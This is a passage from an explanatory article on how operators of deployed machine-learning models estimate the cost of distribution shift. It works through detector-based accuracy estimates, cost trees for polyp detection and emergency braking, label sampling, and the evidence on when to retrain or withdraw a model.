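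The operator also has to choose how many recent inputs to count. In the example, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 inputs and 3 with 1,000, but a longer window reacts more slowly, as with two-sample tests. The flagged share can fall below $f$ by chance, which makes the estimate negative, and the operator then has to treat it as zero.

### Weighting accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs

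The second split requires two accuracies. Developers measure the first on source data held back from training and the second on a calibration set of shifted data. If they have no such set, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest making one, for example by adding noise to ordinary images. The expected accuracy is the weighted average

$$(1 - \hat\pi)\, a_{\text{familiar}} + \hat\pi\, a_{\text{shifted}}.$$

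With accuracies of 93% and 25%, the overall accuracy in the example is $0.824 \times 93\% + 0.176 \times 25\% = 81\%$. The two accuracies are close to those the researchers measured on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different surroundings.

The tests of the method used streams of images from five datasets, with a chosen share of the batches in each stream replaced by images from other settings. They compared the tree's estimate with the usual practice of assuming that accuracy stays at its source level. The tree's estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. The usual practice did about as well when few batches were shifted, but when more were shifted, its error was often ten times as large as the tree's.

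The size of the error depended on how much accuracy varied between the shifted settings:

| Dataset | Accuracy on familiar test images | Accuracy in other settings | Balanced accuracy of best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ (objects in different surroundings) | 94% | 24% to 27% | 0.90 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 91% | 31% | 0.89 |
| Office-31 (objects from different cameras) | 39% | 5% | 0.89 |
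| Office-Home (photographs, clip art, paintings) | 40% | 11% to 30% | 0.61 |
| Polyps in colonoscopy images | 87% | 33% to 74% | 0.75 |

In the first three datasets, the model did about equally badly in every new setting, so a calibration set from one setting was a good guide to the others. In the last two, the calibration set wasn't a good guide, and the estimates were worse.

The tests were easier than a real deployment in two ways. First, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used the most accurate detector for each dataset, which an operator can't identify before the shift occurs. The best detector for Office-31 was hardly better than guessing on NICO++, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Second, every batch was entirely familiar or entirely shifted. When the researchers mixed familiar and shifted images within batches, the errors grew so much that scoring images one at a time worked better. For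 batches, they also estimated the share whose accuracy was within the normal range for source data, instead of the error rate.

### The same flags with different accuracies

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes $d$ and $f$ are the same in deployment as in testing. Like any confusion-matrix correction, it fails when the inputs within a class change, for example if the shifted inputs in deployment are of a kind the detector rarely catches.

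The second assumption is that the model does as well on the shifted inputs in deployment as on those in the calibration set. In each row of the table below, the detector flags 200 of 1,000 inputs.

| What is true in deployment | Shifted inputs | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as measured in testing | 17.6% | 81% |
| The detector catches only 50% of shifted inputs | 33% | 70% |
| The detector flags 15% of familiar inputs | 6.7% | 88% |
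| The model is right about 80% of shifted inputs | 17.6% | 91% |

The operator would therefore see the same flags whether the model's error rate was 9% or 30%. The tree also uses a fixed accuracy for familiar inputs, so it would miss a concept shift that makes the model worse on them.

The tree is still better than a bare count of flags because the operator has to write down the figures the conclusion depends on. An operator who doesn't know the model's accuracy on shifted inputs can try a low and a high value and see whether the decision changes.

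### Attaching costs to the outcomes

The operator assigns each outcome in the tree a cost, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results to get the expected cost. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did this for a system that finds polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their tree for the version with a detector has an extra split for whether the detector flags the image, because a flag calls in a clinician.

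| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| The model finds the polyp | \$635 |
| A clinician steps in, and the model would have been wrong | \$1,905 |
| A clinician steps in, and the model would have been right | \$1,955 |
| The model misses the polyp | \$6,735 |

The examination costs \$635, a missed polyp adds \$6,100 over the patient's lifetime, and marking healthy tissue as a polyp adds nothing. The cost of a review allows for the chance that the clinician also misses the polyp. A review costs \$50 less if the model would have been wrong, because the image is then useful for further training. The researchers base the figures on American medical costs but offer them mainly as an illustration.

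They set the highest tolerable cost at \$1,925 per patient, the cost of having a clinician review every case. Above that, the hospital would do better without the model. The system without a detector exceeded this limit when about 40% of images were shifted, and the system with one exceeded it at about 90%.

Those costs also imply a rule for individual cases. If the model's chance of missing the polyp is $e$, relying on it costs $635 + 6100e$ on average, so review is cheaper when

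$$635 + 6100e > 1925, \quad \text{or} \quad e > \frac{1290}{6100} \approx 21\%.$$

A fallback is worth using when the probability of an error, times the harm it does, exceeds the additional cost of the fallback. For the polyps, nearly all of that additional cost comes from the risk that the clinician makes a mistake. An unnecessary review adds \$1,320, about 22% of \$6,100, so the figures imply that clinicians miss roughly one polyp in five and that their time is free. The 21% rule therefore compares the model's chance of missing the polyp with the clinician's. If a review also took \$300 of the clinician's time, the threshold would rise to 26%.

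The 40% figure depends on the kind of shift. The model failed on about 10% of familiar validation images and on 41% of shifted images, averaged over the three shifted collections. At those rates, its overall error rate passes 21% when about 36% of images are shifted, which is close to the reported 40%. But the failure rate ranged from 26% in the easiest collection to 67% in the hardest. The system would become too expensive at a shift rate of about 20% if all the shifted images came from the hardest collection, and at about 70% if they all came from the easiest.

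The tree also substantially underestimated the true cost for the system without a detector at high shift rates. Underestimating the cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a hospital relying on the estimate would keep the system running for too long.

### Whether to review the flagged cases

We can apply these costs to the 200 flagged inputs in the first example if we assume they are colonoscopy images. If the model is right on 25% of shifted images and 93% of familiar ones, whether or not they are flagged, it is wrong on 122 of the 200, or 61%. Reviewing all 200 adds \$258,000 and avoids errors that would cost about \$744,000. The model is wrong on only 8.5% of the 800 images that the detector accepted, so the hospital should leave those to the model.

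If the model is actually right about 80% of shifted images, it is wrong about only 35 of the flagged ones, or 17%. Those errors would cost about \$211,000, which is less than the reviews would, so acting on the flags loses the hospital money even though the detector performs equally well in both cases. Reviewing the flagged images breaks even when the model's accuracy on shifted images is about 75%.

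Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also used the tree to compare possible improvements to the polyp system. Raising the detector's accuracy lowered the expected cost more than raising the model's accuracy by the same amount. That ranking depends on the costs and how often shifts occur, so another hospital would have to repeat the calculation with its own figures.

### Choosing a detector's settings by the cost of the whole system

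In the polyp case, the detector's threshold was already fixed. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, chose the settings of a detector and a model together, so as to minimise the expected cost of the system as a whole. Their car brakes if an object detector sees an obstacle or an OOD detector flags the camera image. They define the system's risk, which is an expected cost, as

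$$\sum_i P(E_i)\, S(E_i),$$

where $E_i$ is a type of failure and $S(E_i)$ its severity. There are two types. Failing to brake for an obstacle has a severity of 3, because it can cause a head-on collision. Braking for nothing has a severity of 1, because another car may run into the back. With those numbers, a car should brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 25%.

Adding an OOD detector reduces missed obstacles but causes more needless stops. It also takes up computing time. The OOD detector and the object detector had to share one small processor and finish within 250 milliseconds, and the system discarded late results. Larger images made the object detector more accurate but also made it miss more deadlines.

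The researchers added artificial rain to images from a simulated town and tested the system on them. They counted images above 10% on their rain scale as OOD, because the object detector began to deteriorate at that level. They tried different image sizes and types of OOD detector, trained both networks for each combination, and found the pair of thresholds with the lowest expected cost.

| | Object detector alone | With an OOD detector |
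|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.634 | 0.210 |
| Object detector's image size | 192 × 192 pixels | 160 × 160 pixels |
| Object detector's confidence threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Share of processor time in use | 92.5% | 92.3% |

The best settings for the object detector changed when it was paired with an OOD detector. They now included smaller images, which left time for the OOD detector to run, and a lower confidence threshold for reporting obstacles. The type of OOD detector that reconstructs each image did worse in every experiment because it missed so many deadlines. Choosing the two components separately by accuracy could have made the car more dangerous.

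The two expected costs differ by 0.423, which is a relative reduction of 67%, not the 42.3% reduction in risk that Yuhas and Easwaran describe.

Most of the remaining cost came from needless braking, and their comparison leaves open whether the best design beats a car that brakes at every image. Such a car would be useless, but it would never miss an obstacle, and its expected cost would equal the share of images without one. If a fifth of the images showed an empty road, that cost would be 0.20, lower than the best design's. Their result also holds only if obstacles and rain are as common on the road as in the test images, which Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge may be impossible to guarantee with real data.

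### Possible responses to an alarm

In the safety-engineering process that Hodge and colleagues describe, developers write an update strategy before deployment. It specifies the immediate action for each alert, how to assess the alert's impact and how to correct the problem. These are separate decisions, and the operator can choose the immediate action without knowing how to correct the problem.

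| Response | Main costs | When it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Use the fallback for flagged cases | Staff time, delays, correct predictions lost | The chance of error among flagged cases is above the cost threshold |
| Label a random sample | Experts' time | The result could change the decision |
| Repair the data pipeline | Engineers' time | The fault is known and its repair would improve performance |
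| Retrain the model | Labels, computing, new tests, possible new errors | Recent labels exist and the change is likely to last |
| Withdraw the model | All its correct predictions | The fallback is cheaper than the whole system |

The operator can start a fallback immediately and easily reverse it. When a fault such as a failed join has caused the shift, repair comes before retraining, because a model retrained on faulty records would learn the fault. If the alarm follows a software update, the quickest repair may be to roll back to the previous version.

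### How many labels to buy

A random sample of recent inputs estimates the current error rate whatever the type of shift. For an error rate near $e$ and a 95% margin of $m$ on either side, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

labels. Near an error rate of 10%, a margin of 5 points takes about 140 labels, a margin of 2 points about 860 and a margin of 1 point about 3,500. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels.

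The operator needs more labels when the model's error rate is close to the threshold for review, but a wrong decision there also loses less money. In the polyp example, the hospital wants to know whether the model is wrong about more than 21% of flagged images. If the true figure is 61%, 20 labelled images would probably be enough to tell, with a margin of error of about 21 points. If it is 17%, the hospital would need about 340 labels to get a margin small enough to exclude 21%. However, reviewing all 200 flagged images by mistake at 17% would waste only about \$47,000, while failing to review them at 61% would lose \$486,000.

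Estimating the overall error rate requires labels from both flagged and accepted inputs. The operator can sample the two groups separately and weight each group's error rate by its share of all inputs. In the example, $0.2 \times 61\% + 0.8 \times 8.5\%$ gives an overall error rate of 19%, which matches the tree.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build a complete procedure around such samples. Their controller, Drift2Act, works as follows:

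1. Monitor the inputs, the model's uncertainty and, where labels exist, its calibration. Use these signals to estimate how likely each type of drift is.
2. Request more labels when the signals suggest a change, choosing inputs at random from the recent window.
3. Compute an upper bound on the current error rate that holds at all times with high probability.
4. If the bound is below a fixed limit, keep operating and allow only inexpensive corrections, such as recalibrating the model's probabilities.
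5. If the bound is above the limit, switch to the fallback and prepare a rollback or retraining.

The controller has a fixed budget of labels, a cost for each action and a minimum waiting time between major interventions. Without the waiting time, a system could retrain again before anyone had seen the effect of the last attempt.

The sequential tests with labels let the model run until there is strong evidence of harm, whereas Drift2Act stops it until there is strong evidence of safety. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 12% and a sample of 140 inputs contains 14 errors, so the error rate is probably between 5% and 15%. Because this range includes the limit, a test for harm would raise no alarm, but Drift2Act would switch to the fallback. The stricter rule makes sense when errors are dangerous and the fallback is tolerable.

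Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no periods of unsafe operation, at moderate cost, on tissue images, a collection of pictures in different styles and an artificial data stream. They also report better results than retraining on a schedule or monitoring with alarms alone. The cost matters as much as the safety figure, because a system that never acts on its predictions would be perfectly safe. The guarantee also needs labels for the current window after at most a short delay. A pathologist can label a tissue image that quickly, but a lender has to wait to learn whether a new loan will be repaid.

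### Should an alarm trigger retraining?

Retraining is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would cost more than the retraining. Suppose a new model would cut the error rate by 4 percentage points, each error costs \$20 and retraining costs \$15,000. If the new conditions last for 50,000 predictions, retraining prevents 2,000 errors, which would have cost \$40,000. If they last for 10,000, it prevents 400 errors, which would have cost \$8,000, less than the retraining. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier method that follows this kind of rule, and notes that a detected change doesn't by itself make retraining beneficial.

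The hospital study by Subasri and colleagues supports retraining after alarms. They simulated running their model, which predicts deaths in hospital, from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, they tested for a shift in the latest 14 days of patients, using only the model's outputs. When the test detected a shift, they updated the model on recent patients, whose labels had arrived by then. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic.

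The size of that benefit is uncertain. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, at best barely better than guessing, so the figure may be a misprint. Subasri and colleagues also chose the length of the training period, the test's threshold and other settings by comparing results in the same simulation. Those settings might do worse in the next pandemic, and the researchers say other hospitals would need to find their own.

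A larger comparison, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), favours retraining at fixed intervals over retraining when the recent error rate passes a threshold or when a detector called ADWIN finds a change in the error rate. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data and on data about network attacks and loan defaults. Each policy had the same maximum number of retraining runs, and a new model took effect only after a delay.

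When models stayed fixed between retraining runs, periodic retraining beat both triggers (an error threshold and ADWIN) after sudden and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. The triggers did better only when conditions alternated between two states. The error threshold used most of its allowed retraining runs on random fluctuations before the real change. ADWIN missed gradual changes and left much of its allowance unused.

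The delay also blocked some retraining runs, because the system couldn't start one while another was in progress. If a run takes 520 steps and runs are scheduled every 500, every second run is blocked, so an operator who plans 20 updates gets about 10.

These triggers had an advantage over input monitors because they used the true label of every case immediately after the prediction. In another set of simulations, the model also learned from each new label as it arrived, and Dasari's choice of policy then made no practical difference. This result doesn't help an operator whose labels arrive months late.

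Dasari's selection of data may have biased the results against the triggers. He dropped datasets on which the shift didn't reliably harm the model, including a set of card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted without a consistent loss of performance. An important reason to wait for an alarm is to avoid retraining when nothing is wrong, and tests that contain only harmful shifts can't show that benefit.

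*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a monitored retraining loop with periodic retraining under rules fixed in advance, and included harmless conditions. The loop had a higher cost per item on two types of drift and a lower one on a third, a change of language that hardly affected the original model. On streams with no drift, the loop never retrained, while the periodic policy retrained three times. When the researchers assigned retraining a real cost, they could no longer detect a higher cost for the loop on any type of stream.

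An alarm that uses no labels can also miss the need to retrain. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compared retraining after such an alarm with retraining daily. On artificial, financial and web-traffic data, retraining after an alarm gave predictions nearly as good with far fewer retraining runs (15% as many on the artificial data). It did much worse on heartbeat recordings, where the relationship between inputs and labels drifted. By contrast, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found similar accuracy whether models were retrained periodically or only after a change in how malware samples clustered.

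The evidence therefore doesn't support automatic retraining after every input alarm. If retraining is cheap and labels are plentiful, a regular schedule is hard to improve on. If retraining is expensive, the operator can buy labels after an alarm and retrain only if those labels show a loss worth correcting.

### Errors that retraining can introduce

A new model can be worse than the one it replaces. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts weeks of dangerously high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided the records of 496 patients into six successive batches and compared four policies: retraining on all past data, on a random sample of it, on the latest batch only, or not at all.

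Training on all past data or on the random sample gave the best and most stable performance. Training on only the latest batch made performance fluctuate more and widened the differences between groups of patients. The random sample was about the size of one batch, so the latest batch probably did worse because it covered a narrow range of patients, not because it had too little data. Retraining sometimes gave worse results than never retraining.

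Bilionis and colleagues also tracked how often a patient's prediction flipped between one version of the model and the next. Two versions can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many patients, and a doctor who sees the warnings would find those disagreements hard to explain. An operator can count these flips without labels by running both versions on the same recent cases before releasing the new one.

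Their finding appears to conflict with that of Subasri and colleagues, who got the best results from only the previous 60 days of data. But Subasri and colleagues continued training a network that had already learned from earlier years' data, whereas Bilionis and colleagues trained each new model from scratch. Even so, the Toronto network began to lose what it had learned when an update ran too long.

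A successful model can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. If doctors respond to a warning and save the patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived. A model trained on many such records may learn that these patients are safe. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation study in which retrained clinical models did worse than the original in every scenario. The researchers advised model developers to simulate each model's updating strategy at every site where it will be used. They also recommended tracking how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions.

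If no available update is good enough, the operator can withdraw the model. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of medical AI, mentions a widely used sepsis alert system that had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the change in patients. In the polyp example, a hospital whose model and detector together cost \$2,100 per patient would save \$175 on each one by returning to clinicians alone, even if the model were still right about most cases.
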